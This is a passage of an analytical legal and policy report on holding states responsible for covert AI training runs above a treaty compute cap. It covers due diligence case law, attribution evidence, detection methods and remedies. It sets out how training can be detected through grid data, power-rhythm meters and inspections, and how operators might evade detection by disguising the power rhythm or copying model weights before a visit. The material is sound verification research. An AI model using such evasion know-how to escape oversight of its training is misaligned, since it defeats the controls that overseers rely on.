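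If the state doesn't resolve the concern, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council has agreed, other parties may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it until the inspectors get in. But the Council must decide by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. If A or C were one of them, it could block the inspection, and its rivals would have only its denial and their own intelligence. An assessor should treat a blocked inspection much like Pakistan's refusal to let anyone question Khan. The government has given up its best chance to show that it didn't know, though this doesn't prove that it did.

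If neither state acts, the run continues for another 53 days after both governments receive the address, and in that time performs about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three-quarters of its total. Albania was responsible for failing to act when it had less than two hours. If the notice arrived only on day 80, a week after the run had ended, neither state could be blamed for not halting it then, but both would still have to find the model, establish who trained it and report what they learned.

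## Judging whether a state supervised its firms properly

A government that received no notice of a covert training run may still be at fault, because proper supervision might have revealed it. To judge whether it is, an assessor needs a standard of supervision that works for both rich and poor states. International courts and arbitrators have developed one over about 150 years, mostly in disputes about warships, pollution and seabed mining.

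### Where the standard comes from

In an early case, from 1862, the privately owned Laird shipyard at Birkenhead, England, built a warship for an agent of the American Confederacy, although Britain was neutral in the American Civil War. The United States minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials were still considering the evidence when the ship left on a supposed trial trip. As the *Alabama*, it captured more than 60 American ships.

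The 1871 treaty governing the arbitration of this dispute referred specifically to due diligence, as Ridings (2025) notes in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European government lawyers. The arbitrators found that Britain had not exercised due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million. They rejected Britain's argument that its own law gave officials too little power to stop the ship. A government that says its AI regulator had no power to enter a data centre should expect the same answer today.

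The modern list of duties comes largely from *Pulp Mills* (2010), in which Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills planned for the river on their border. A Finnish company, Botnia, built one of them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor public and private operators. The state must also assess the likely effects before allowing a project that could do serious harm across a border.

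The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising the mills without first informing the joint river commission. It rejected Argentina's pollution claim because Argentina could not show that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill had done the alleged harm. A state that never reported a large training run could likewise breach its reporting duty even if it had regulated the firm well.

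ITLOS's seabed opinion, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), recounts that Nauru had sponsored a company that wanted to explore for minerals in international waters. Nauru had neither the money nor the technology to do the mining itself, and it feared that a liability claim could far exceed its means. It asked for guidance on whether states like itself could manage that risk, which led to the opinion.

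The tribunal's seabed chamber gave Nauru part of what it wanted, holding that a sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for what its contractor does. But a contract with the company is not enough, and the sponsor also needs laws, regulations and administrative measures. The chamber refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries, because companies would then look for "sponsoring States of convenience". It allowed for differences in states' resources mainly for precautions against uncertain risks.

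Two climate opinions set out the standard most fully: one from ITLOS in May 2024 and the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). According to Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025), both built on *Pulp Mills*. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must exercise "adequate vigilance to make such a system function efficiently". Whether it has done enough is an objective question, not one left largely to its own discretion. A state that fails to regulate private emitters is responsible for that omission, even if their emissions aren't attributable to it.

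According to the 2025 opinion, as quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the standard of care becomes more demanding as harm becomes more likely and more serious. A state fails to meet it if it disregards plausible indications of a serious risk. Both courts called the climate standard "stringent", but Ridings points out that neither explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not.

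### Five things to check

Applied to AI training, these decisions suggest the following checklist.

| Item | What the state should have | If the risk is high | If the state is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | A ban on training above the cap, and a duty on firms to report large runs and clusters | Cover work that firms do abroad and through subsidiaries | Little allowance, since a law is cheap to pass and other states' texts are free to copy |
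| Licensing | Official approval before a large run or a large lease of chips | Check the customer's owners and the purpose of the run | A short form for the few largest tenants may be enough |
| Inspectors | People with power to enter sites and the skill to read logs | More visits, some of them unannounced | Fewer people, who start with the largest clusters and ask for foreign experts |
| Investigation | Prompt follow-up of tips, missing reports and odd power use | Action within days, because a run may last only weeks | Little allowance if the tip is specific |
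| Penalties | Fines and other sanctions that remove the gain | Loss of the model, and prosecution of managers | Little allowance, since fines bring in money |

These five items are a reasonable reading of the cases, but no court has laid down exactly this list, and a tribunal might weigh them differently or add others. The International Law Commission's first report on due diligence (2026) says the advisory opinions have "given clarity" on the factors to consider. Papadaki (2026), in *In a general manner*, objects that the passage does not clearly establish what those factors are.

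Borrowing so much from environmental law is also somewhat risky. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, urged fellow members of the Commission to establish which elements different fields share before generalising from environmental law. The International Law Association, a body of scholars and practitioners, had already abandoned a study of due diligence because it couldn't find a workable method for comparing fields.

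That caution is justified for AI training. Uruguay knew where Botnia's mill was because the company needed a permit to build it, but a firm that hides a training run won't apply for one. Licensing will therefore catch mainly careless firms, and inspectors and investigators will have to catch the rest.

The standard also changes over time. ITLOS listed scientific and technological information among the factors that determine what diligence requires, and Columbia Law School stresses that a state has to seek out that information. A regulator that still assumed in 2026 that a serious training run needs a 20 MW site would have missed the 5 MW example cluster. According to Oyarzábal, what a state "ought to have known" also expands as technology improves. If cheap monitoring of power use or chip traffic becomes common, a state that doesn't use it will therefore find its ignorance harder to excuse.

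### Whether due diligence is a duty of its own

Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a separate duty or only a measure of how well a state performs its other duties. Supporters of a separate duty rely on the *Corfu Channel* rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Ridings says many governments still use this formula when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace.

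On the other view, an accuser must first name a main obligation, such as a treaty duty to prevent pollution, and then ask whether the state showed due diligence in performing it. Columbia Law School reads the 2025 climate opinion as settling the matter in favour of this view. Ridings, the Commission's rapporteur on the subject, disagrees and says the climate opinions did not address the legal character of due diligence. In a February 2026 lecture, Ridings asked whether the court had even created the possibility of a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

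In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) argues for a third position, that due diligence is a secondary rule. Primary rules set out what states must do, and secondary rules determine when a state is responsible for breaking them. Most lawyers place due diligence among the primary rules. The International Law Commission treated it as a possible secondary rule while preparing its 2001 articles on state responsibility, but the final text has no provision on it.

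The International Law Commission is unlikely to settle this question soon. Its official guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law*, lists the work as in progress, with one report so far. Governments began debating the Commission's latest annual reports at the United Nations on 26 October 2026. Within the Commission, Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary or a secondary rule.

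The dispute hardly matters if an AI treaty obliges states to prevent training above the cap, because the treaty then supplies the main obligation and due diligence is the standard for judging the state's effort. It matters much more if the treaty only forbids states to train models themselves, or if state C never joined. An accuser would then need a separate duty, and would have to answer Ridings's question of which rights of other states bring that duty into play. No state has a general right that foreign companies refrain from training large models. An assessor would do better to find a duty to prevent in the treaty and keep the separate duty as a fallback.

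Ridings also asks whether due diligence brings fault back "through the back door", since the 2001 articles don't generally require proof that a state meant to do wrong. An assessor using the checklist can mostly avoid this problem by comparing the measures the state took with those it could have taken. The state's motives matter only as evidence of what it could have done.

### Why a government may prefer not to look

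If a state can be blamed only for what it actually knew, its government can save money and reduce its risk of blame by not monitoring firms. Spending too little on oversight for this reason is strategic underinvestment.

Suppose minimal oversight costs a state 2 and thorough oversight costs 20, in any unit of money. A firm will carry out a covert training run, and there is a 30% chance that outsiders will expose it. The penalty for a state held responsible is 100, counting sanctions, compensation and lost trust.

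| Rule | Cost of minimal oversight | Cost of thorough oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge brings blame | 2 | 20 |
| The state has a duty to look | 2 + 0.30 × 100 = 32 | 20 |
| The state answers for every run, and thorough oversight stops half of them | 2 + 0.30 × 100 = 32 | 20 + 0.50 × 0.30 × 100 = 35 |

If a government is blamed only for what it knows, neglecting supervision leaves it 18 better off. If it also has a duty to look, neglect leaves it 12 worse off than supervising properly. In this example, the duty makes proper supervision the better choice as long as the chance of exposure is above 18% or, with that chance held at 30%, the penalty is above 60.

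The last row shows a problem with strict responsibility. The state is penalized for every run its inspectors miss, so with these numbers thorough oversight is worth its cost only if it stops more than 60% of runs. A government that doubts its inspectors can do that well has a financial reason not to hire them. This is a decent argument for a duty of effort instead.

The example makes the duty to look seem more effective than it may be, because it assumes that a covert run will certainly happen. If the government thinks the chance is only 50%, the expected penalty for neglect falls to 15 and the total loss from neglect is 17, so neglect is again the better option for the government. The duty would then work only if the state could also face consequences for poor oversight before anything went wrong, for instance through regular reviews by other states.

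The example also leaves out what the government might gain from the run. If a stronger domestic model is worth more than 12 to the government, and it expects to get the model only if nobody looks, it is better off not looking even when it has a duty to look.

A state's third option is to pretend to supervise its firms. Suppose a law, an agency with a website and a handful of staff cost 8 and would satisfy an assessor 70% of the time. The expected cost is 8 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 100, or 17, compared with 20 for honest oversight. Pretence therefore has the lowest expected cost if assessors only check whether an agency exists. The 2025 climate opinion calls for a system that functions, and assessors should hold governments to that standard.

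### Telling choice from incapacity

A state may have a weak regulator because it cannot afford a stronger one or because it chose a weak one, and it will blame a lack of money either way. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these explanations.

The most obvious measure of supervision is the regulator's budget compared with the size of the industry. This is weak evidence on its own because nobody knows the right ratio. It is better to compare the budget with what the same government spends on supervising other things. If a state has 60 officials who collect taxes from data centres and two who inspect them, it can evidently hire people who understand data centres and could have hired more inspectors.

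The strongest evidence against a state is that it refused help. If the treaty's technical body offers to send and pay for inspectors and the government says no, it can't blame a lack of money for its poor supervision. A government might have an honest reason to refuse, such as fear that foreign inspectors would spy on other tenants, but its excuse is weak if it doesn't then propose inspectors from a country it trusts. Oyarzábal argues that international cooperation should help states that can't meet the standard alone. A state that asked for such help and got none has a much better defence.

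Unfilled posts are harder to interpret. A funded post may stay empty because AI companies pay five times as much, which is a difficulty even for rich governments. The assessor should find out whether the government advertised the post, what salary it offered and whether anyone suitable applied, because a government that leaves a post empty for two years without advertising it has chosen not to fill it.

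Ignored warnings also count heavily against a state, because following up a specific warning takes little effort. In 1862, Britain had a capable customs service and a file of evidence about the *Alabama*, but it did not decide promptly what to do.

### The American export-control agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the chip export rules, is a useful test case because its finances are public and its work resembles treaty enforcement. Congress raised its budget from about $191 million in the 2025 financial year to about $235 million in 2026, an increase of 23%. Revenue at Nvidia, the company it most needs to watch, grew by about 65%, from about $130 billion in the year to January 2025 to $216 billion the following year. Relative to Nvidia's sales, the agency's budget fell from about $1.46 per $1,000 to about $1.09.

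These ratios overstate the agency's resources for controlling chips, because the same money pays for controls on machine tools, chemicals and many other goods. They also overstate its task, because many of Nvidia's chips stay in the United States. How the ratios change over time is more informative than their size.

The agency had fewer than 600 staff. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That region includes Malaysia and Singapore, where much of the alleged smuggling took place. Although the United States is the world's largest economy, its one officer there is hardly better than C's two inspectors.

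The United States could not claim that it lacked the means to supervise its firms. The administration asked for about $303 million for the agency for 2026, and Congress provided roughly three-quarters of it. The agency's request does not excuse the shortfall, because the agency and Congress are parts of the same state.

The record on the other items is much better. The agency has laws, a licensing system and heavy penalties, and federal investigators have brought a series of smuggling cases. If these rules were treaty duties, a fair assessor would probably conclude that the effort was serious but had too few inspectors, and would want to see whether the shortage was easing.

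### The frontier AI laws of three American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers. None of these laws was written to enforce a compute cap, so it would be unfair to call them failures. They are the closest thing the United States has to domestic oversight of training, but oversight that could enforce a cap would have to go much further.

| Law | Takes effect | What would help to enforce a cap |
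|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Registration of large developers, safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

The audits are the most useful part, because an auditor with access to a developer's accounts might well notice $14 million of unexplained chip rental. Morrison Foerster describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. California's whistleblower rules are also worth having, because insiders exposed many of the hidden state programmes of the past.

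The California and New York laws leave large gaps, though. California's applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the example run and a hundred times the treaty's cap. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A mid-sized firm could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP every few months without having to give either state a safety framework or an incident report.

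No state on this list requires a developer to get approval before it trains a model, and none routinely sends its own inspectors to data centres. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York. That is about 7% of the rent for the example run, so a firm could treat it as a business expense.

If the United States pleaded ignorance under a treaty, the federal government's attitude would matter as much as these details. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the country needed a single national policy. A national law could work better than three different state laws. But if the federal government got rid of the state laws without replacing them, it could not then claim that it had no way of knowing what its firms were training.

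### State C's two inspectors

Whether two inspectors are enough depends on how C uses them. Suppose they work as a pair and visit one site a week for 45 weeks a year. If C has 90 data centres and they visit each in turn, they reach every site once every two years. The chance that they visit the site hosting the example run during its 73 days is 73 ÷ 730, or 10%.

If the two inspectors instead visit the ten sites with the most AI chips every three months, they use 40 visits a year and have five left for tips. For a site on that list, the chance of a visit during the run rises to 73 ÷ 91, or about 80%, which is eight times as high as before with no extra staff. The inspectors would still have to recognise the job as training, and a tenant trying to hide it could pause it for the day.

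To draw up such a list, C must know where the chips are. It needs a law that requires data centres to declare large clusters and name their main tenants, and it could check the declarations against the electricity company's records. None of this is expensive, so having a small inspectorate doesn't excuse a state that hasn't done it.

Money is also less scarce than C may suggest. At $2 per chip-hour, the 4,000 chips earn about $70 million in rent over a full year. A 1% levy would raise about $700,000, enough to hire several more inspectors. Nauru worried about liabilities it could never afford, whereas C needs only a small share of what the industry already earns on its territory. If C kept the levy at zero to attract foreign customers, it chose to have too few inspectors.

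On the evidence so far, C has probably failed to supervise its firms properly. That finding would change if C could produce a declaration law, a plan for site visits based on chip numbers, and a request for foreign help that nobody answered. C would then have used the means it had, and missing one 5 MW site would not breach a duty of effort. If the file instead shows that C turned down an offer of inspectors, the two it employed would appear to have been for show.

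A's supervision deserves at least as much attention, because A has the parent firm, a state-owned bank and presumably more money. Besides requiring its firms to report training abroad, A could have used the bank. Columbia Law School reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in its own climate opinion, said states should make public finance for polluting activities conditional on strict compliance with national climate rules. That is a regional court's view on a different subject, but the idea is easy to apply here. A clause in the loan agreement requiring the borrower to declare any training above 10²² FLOP would have cost A nothing, and the firm would have had to lie to its own lender to evade it.

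## Proving the state's part in a covert training run

The earlier steps assumed that inspectors had found the run and knew which firm was behind it. In a real dispute, an accuser has to prove both and then separately prove what the state did, because someone other than this firm may have done the training, or the firm may have done it without the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction, for cyber operations that an AI system starts, between whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. In its framework, a finding on one does not entail a finding on another.

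How hard it is to prove the state's part also depends on what the state is accused of. Neglect is the easiest to prove, because records of a regulator's budget, staff and unanswered letters usually exist. Proving that the state knew of the run is harder, and proving that it ordered the run is hardest, since the order may have left no record.

| Evidence | The run took place | This firm did it | The state's part |
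|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Shows how much capacity is missing | Names the owner, who may only be a landlord | Only if a state body bought the chips |
| Electricity data | Shows an unexplained load | Names the electricity customer | Neglect, if officials had the data and ignored it |
| Power meter at the data centre | Strong sign of training | No | Neglect, if officials ignored the alarms |
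| Site inspection | Logs and saved copies of the model | Accounts and engineers | Rarely |
| Intelligence | Often | Often | Yes, if it reaches officials |
| Insiders | Yes | Yes | Only from the few who dealt with officials |

### Chips and electricity

Chip accounting compares the number of chips manufacturers have sold with the number investigators can trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The 4,000 chips in the example case are 0.4% of that million, so chip accounting can't rule out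 a cluster of that size.

It might not even count those chips as missing. Their owner, a data-centre company in state C, may appear in the records as an ordinary buyer, in which case the chips could be among the 78% throughout the covert run. The building would also have to be found. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located the facilities for just 15% of the chips. Satellites help least with small sites. An image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size.

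Electricity records could reveal some of the sites that satellites miss. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether American grid data could expose undeclared clusters as small as 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. With cooling, such a cluster would draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 households. A cluster with its own meter would stand out because most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW, only six had a nearly constant load.

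To find a cluster behind a larger customer's meter, inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall calculated how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one 16-chip site within two years. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would need more than a thousand such sites, would take about 270 visits a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 2,600, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the example run, about 24,000. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the inspections look manageable for the largest runs but would need a whole new inspectorate for the smallest. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. On a more pessimistic assumption about where small clusters could hide, the figure for 10²⁵ FLOP rises to about 40,000.

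A two-year search is slow for a run that may last 73 days. A more serious limit for state responsibility is that Parshall's conclusion covers only a government searching its own territory with meter data it trusts. If state C were protecting the tenant, it could also be supplying the data. Grid monitoring therefore works well for a government supervising its own firms, but much less well for foreigners who suspect that government.

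Grid data also wouldn't show whether training took place in a known commercial data centre, where everyone expects a heavy, steady load. A meter at the building might show this, because training alternates between bursts of computation and short pauses while the chips exchange results, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall about once a second. The software described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) follows that rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

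They also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised runs also needed 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. If the same held for the example, the run would take 141 to 268 days instead of 73, giving inspectors much longer to find it.

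These results come from simulated power data, and the meter detects a rhythm that other workloads can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues put the false-alarm rate for the full-day test at 0.1%. If C had 90 data centres and tested each one daily, it would get about 33 false alarms a year. One alarm justifies a visit, but a week of alarms at the same site is not seven times as strong as evidence, because a lawful job with a similar rhythm would trigger the meter every day.

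### Inspectors, intelligence and insiders

An inspector inside the building can answer most of the questions that a meter can't. The logs record what the chips computed, and a saved copy of the model is close to conclusive evidence of the training run. The log-ins also help to connect the run to the firm, but they will seldom link it to a ministry in state A.

People can supply the missing evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people rather than devices: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It lists those who would know about an undeclared cluster, including researchers, maintenance crews, chip suppliers, finance staff, and the officials who deliberated on the violation or ordered it. A technician in C could easily prove that the run happened but know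 nothing about A's part in it. Only the officials and the few managers who dealt with them could testify that A gave an order.

A project's size is therefore a poor guide to how likely the state's role is to leak. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but only five people might know of a minister's order, however large the project. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of engineers a violation needs. That would make the run harder to prove, but would have less effect on proving the order, which already depends on a few witnesses.

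Rewards for informants have a similar bias. Baker and colleagues note that money could encourage false allegations, so they suggest paying only for claims that someone can independently confirm. This safeguard is sensible, but it means the scheme would mostly attract witnesses to the run rather than to the state's part in it, because an inspector can confirm a hidden cluster by visiting it, while a conversation with a minister may be impossible to confirm.

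Intelligence agencies can eavesdrop on a government's officials without that government's cooperation. However, outsiders can't easily check what an agency reports, and the agency may refuse to reveal its source. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This should work fairly well for finding clusters, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. It is less reliable for deciding who gave the orders, because each would also gain from blaming the other's government for what a private firm did.

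MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that a training operation spread over many sites could stay secret. That seems plausible for a large operation. If the conclusion is right, governments will argue less about whether a run took place and more about who was behind it, which the technical methods are least able to show.

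### A worked example: did A direct the run?

Suppose an assessor is satisfied that the firm carried out the run, and thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that A directed it. This starting figure is a judgment about how often governments direct such runs, and no data supports it.

For each new piece of evidence, the assessor estimates how many times more likely it would be if A had directed the run than if A had not. The assessor then multiplies the odds that A directed the run by this number, called the likelihood ratio, to get the new odds.

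| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that A directed the run | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judgment | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A state bank lent the money | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| The firm briefed a ministry | 3 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| An insider produces a copy of an instruction | 10 | 60 to 9 | 87% |

The last figure is 60 ÷ (60 + 9). With the loan and the briefing alone, it is still more likely than not that A gave no order. The insider's document raises the probability of an order the most.

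The starting estimate has a large effect on the conclusion. An assessor who began at 2% would end at 55% on the same evidence, and one who began at 30% would end at 96%. A's allies and rivals could both reason correctly and still disagree, so an assessor should disclose the starting figure.

Multiplying 2 by 3 is correct only if, once the assessor has taken the loan into account, the briefing is still three times as likely if A directed the run. Suppose A's state bank requires every large borrower to brief the finance ministry. The firm would then brief the ministry whether or not A directed the run, so the briefing might be only 1.2 times as likely if A did. The odds after both signs are then 2.4 to 9, a probability of 21% instead of 40%, and the insider's document raises it to 73% instead of 87%. With a dozen related signs, multiplying as if each were independent could turn a weak suspicion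 into near certainty.

Many reports from one source are only about as reliable as that source. Intelligence agencies have overlooked this, with serious results. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. A presidential commission later found that virtually all of their information on the laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

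The ratio of 10 for the insider's document also needs checking. It would be right if such a copy surfaced in 20% of cases where A had given an order and in 2% of cases where A had not, for example because someone forged it. If more forgeries raised the second figure to 4%, the ratio would fall to 5 and the result to 77%. An investigator should probably spend time establishing where the document came from rather than looking for another sign as weak as the loan.

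All these figures are conditional on the run having taken place and this firm having done it. If the assessor is 95% sure of the run and, given the run, 90% sure of the firm, the chance that the whole accusation is true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.87, or about 74%. The figures can be multiplied because each is conditional on the facts before it. A genuine instruction that named the firm and the run would also raise the figures for the run and the firm.

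The briefing leaves the chance that A directed the run at 40%, but if the firm told the ministry how large the run would be, the briefing nearly proves that A knew about it. An accuser who has the briefing should usually argue that A failed to stop the run, rather than wait for evidence of an order that may never have existed.

### What a court, a council and a government need

International judges describe their standards of proof in words rather than percentages. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide, and in the *Corfu Channel* case it accepted inferences if they left no reasonable doubt. An 87% probability that A gave the order leaves more than one chance in eight that it didn't, which seems like a reasonable doubt. Even if a court accepted weaker proof for a training run, it would probably want the insider to testify or the document to be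 authenticated. The case would also take years, and the court could hear it only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction.

A treaty council is a political body and can act on less proof than a court. In 2020 investigators from the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017, although Syria had not given them access. According to HSToday, the OPCW's council criticised Syria for refusing access and treated the attacks as showing that it had not declared all its chemical weapons. The council tries to reach consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to the OPCW's web guide *Executive Council*.

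The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its Executive Council determine that a party has violated the agreement but sets no standard of proof. In practice, the standard would be whatever evidence persuaded every member, because the council decides by consensus. Daley argues that no technical protocol can settle who should judge ambiguous evidence or how much risk a government should accept. The treaty settles the first question by making the council the judge, and the council includes the two governments most likely to be accused.

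A government acting on intelligence has to convince only its own leaders. The draft's last-resort protective actions, up to military strikes, require only "credible evidence" that a state "or other actor" is breaking the limits to build superintelligence. The evidence need not show that A directed anyone. A government needs to know where the cluster is and what it is doing to stop it, but needs proof of A's role only to hold A responsible. The standard for the draft's most drastic measures is therefore fairly low. The council reviews these measures afterwards, but if the review also needs consensus, a council member that ordered a strike could block a finding against itself.

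Accusers can take milder steps on weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in rising order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. At 40%, asking A for the loan file would be fair, but sanctions for directing the run would be hard to justify.

A strict standard of proof also weakens deterrence. Parshall uses a textbook condition under which a rational actor cheats only if the chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A firm is caught if inspectors find the run, but a government that directed the firm is caught only if someone also proves its part. If inspectors would find the run 95% of the time and accusers could prove the government's part in a fifth of those cases, the government's chance of getting caught would be 19%. The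 firm would then cheat only if its gain were more than 19 times its penalty, while the government would cheat if its gain were just a quarter of its penalty. Penalizing the government for neglect, which is easier to prove, would narrow that gap.

### Who can block an inspection

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires "credible information" and the council's consensus for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. It does not require an accused member to abstain, so the United States or China, the council's first two members, could block an inspection on its own territory. If A were one of them, it could also block an inspection in C to protect its firm, even if C would admit the inspectors.

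The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, the OPCW explains, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it. A party can also request a special session of all the parties if its doubts remain 60 days after it asked the council for clarification, or sooner if the matter is urgent. Sixty days would cover 82% of the example run, so the ordinary timetable is too slow for AI, but it does let an accuser take its case beyond the council. The draft AI treaty has no assembly of all its parties, and the United States and China have vetoes in the UN Security Council as well.

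The consensus rule has a reasonable defence. Neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets its main rival send inspectors into any data centre the rival names, and the veto doesn't affect the continuous monitoring that parties accept at declared clusters. Easier rules don't guarantee inspections either, as no party requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

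Even without a veto, the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory, and the inspected party must approve the inspectors. Daley describes a similar limit in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Twenty visits are enough to follow up good leads, but Parshall's random searches would require hundreds or thousands, and other parties would have to rely on the host state's own inspectors for these, even when they suspected that state.

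A veto is also modest evidence that A directed the run. It is only modest because A may be protecting military secrets in the same building. If A were one and a half times as likely to block the visit when it had directed the run as when it had not, the assessor's estimate of the probability that A directed it would rise from 40% to 50%.

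## Legal consequences for the state and the firm

In principle, a state that failed to prevent a covert training run owes the same kinds of remedy as a state that carried one out. In practice, the consequences for failing to prevent a run are usually much lighter, and a government that wanted the model may be content to be held responsible only for that failure.

### What a responsible state owes

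The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 30, the state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and, "if circumstances so require", promise not to repeat it. Article 31 also requires "full reparation", which can take three forms. Restitution restores the situation before the breach, compensation covers damage measurable in money, and satisfaction is an acknowledgement or apology. If the state's constitution protected the firm's property, the state might have to pay the firm for the model, but it would still have to deal with the model.

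The duty to stop has little effect once the training run has ended. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration concerned two French agents who had helped to sink a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand. France had promised to keep them on a Pacific island for three years but let them leave early. The three years were over by the time the arbitrators ruled in 1990, so they did not order France to send the agents back. A training run of 73 days will nearly always finish before a tribunal rules. Under Article 14, a completed breach doesn't continue just because its effects do, so unless the treaty also forbids keeping the model, an accuser has to rely on restitution to reach the model.

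Compensation may be small even if A ordered the run, because training a model causes other states little measurable financial loss by itself. They could perhaps claim the cost of their investigation. A rival company's lost sales would probably be too remote. The claim would be much larger if somebody used the model in a cyberattack, but then the accuser would also have to prove that the breach caused the attack.

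### Undoing a trained model

Restoring the earlier situation would mean that nobody has the model. In the example, the finished weights (the numbers that make up the model) would be about 600 gigabytes, and the firm could copy them in about eight minutes. A firm that hears of an inspection a day ahead therefore has ample time to hide a copy.

Article 35 excuses restitution only to the extent that it is "materially impossible". A state that can't find every copy must still remove the ones it can reach. Before deleting anything, it should halt the training job, then preserve the logs and record a digital fingerprint of the weights, because deletion would otherwise destroy the evidence. The fingerprint would identify an exact copy later, but a firm could defeat it by changing a few of the weights. Deletion also leaves in place any smaller models that the firm has already trained on the original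 model's outputs.

Keeping one sealed copy of the model is reasonable while the case is open, provided the treaty's technical body holds it. If a ministry in A held the copy, A would have gained the model from the breach and might seem to have adopted the training run as its own.

Restitution would not require surrendering the chips, since the data-centre company had them before the run. An accuser could ask for their surrender as a guarantee of non-repetition, but such guarantees are exceptional and courts tend to demand little. In the *LaGrand* case (2001), American officials had not told two arrested Germans of their right to consular help. The United States committed to carrying out measures it had already adopted, and the International Court of Justice accepted this as a sufficient general assurance. A court might likewise be satisfied if A passed a new reporting law and promised to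 enforce it.

### Why failing to prevent a run costs less

If A or C only failed to prevent the run, its breach is that failure, and it owes reparation only for what the failure caused. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, notes that the International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. In its 2025 climate opinion, the court required this link for reparation but not for responsibility, and said the standard may vary with the rule breached and the damage. Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide but owed no compensation because this link was not established.

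The lesser finding can still lead to a large award. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain was awarded the full £843,947 it claimed, although Albania had not laid the mines. A warning would very probably have saved the ships, and the court didn't reduce the award even though someone else was also to blame. Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. Lawyers for an accuser should therefore try to present a similar case, with a specific warning, an easy remedy and a measurable loss.

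The example case meets the first two conditions better than the third, and even the causal link is only partial. Suppose C gets its notice on day 20 and could have shut the cluster down by day 23. The firm would by then have used about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap. Prompt action would have prevented roughly two-thirds of the computation, but the firm would still have had an unlawful model. To hold C responsible for the whole model, an accuser must show that ordinary supervision would have exposed the run in its first week, before it passed the cap.

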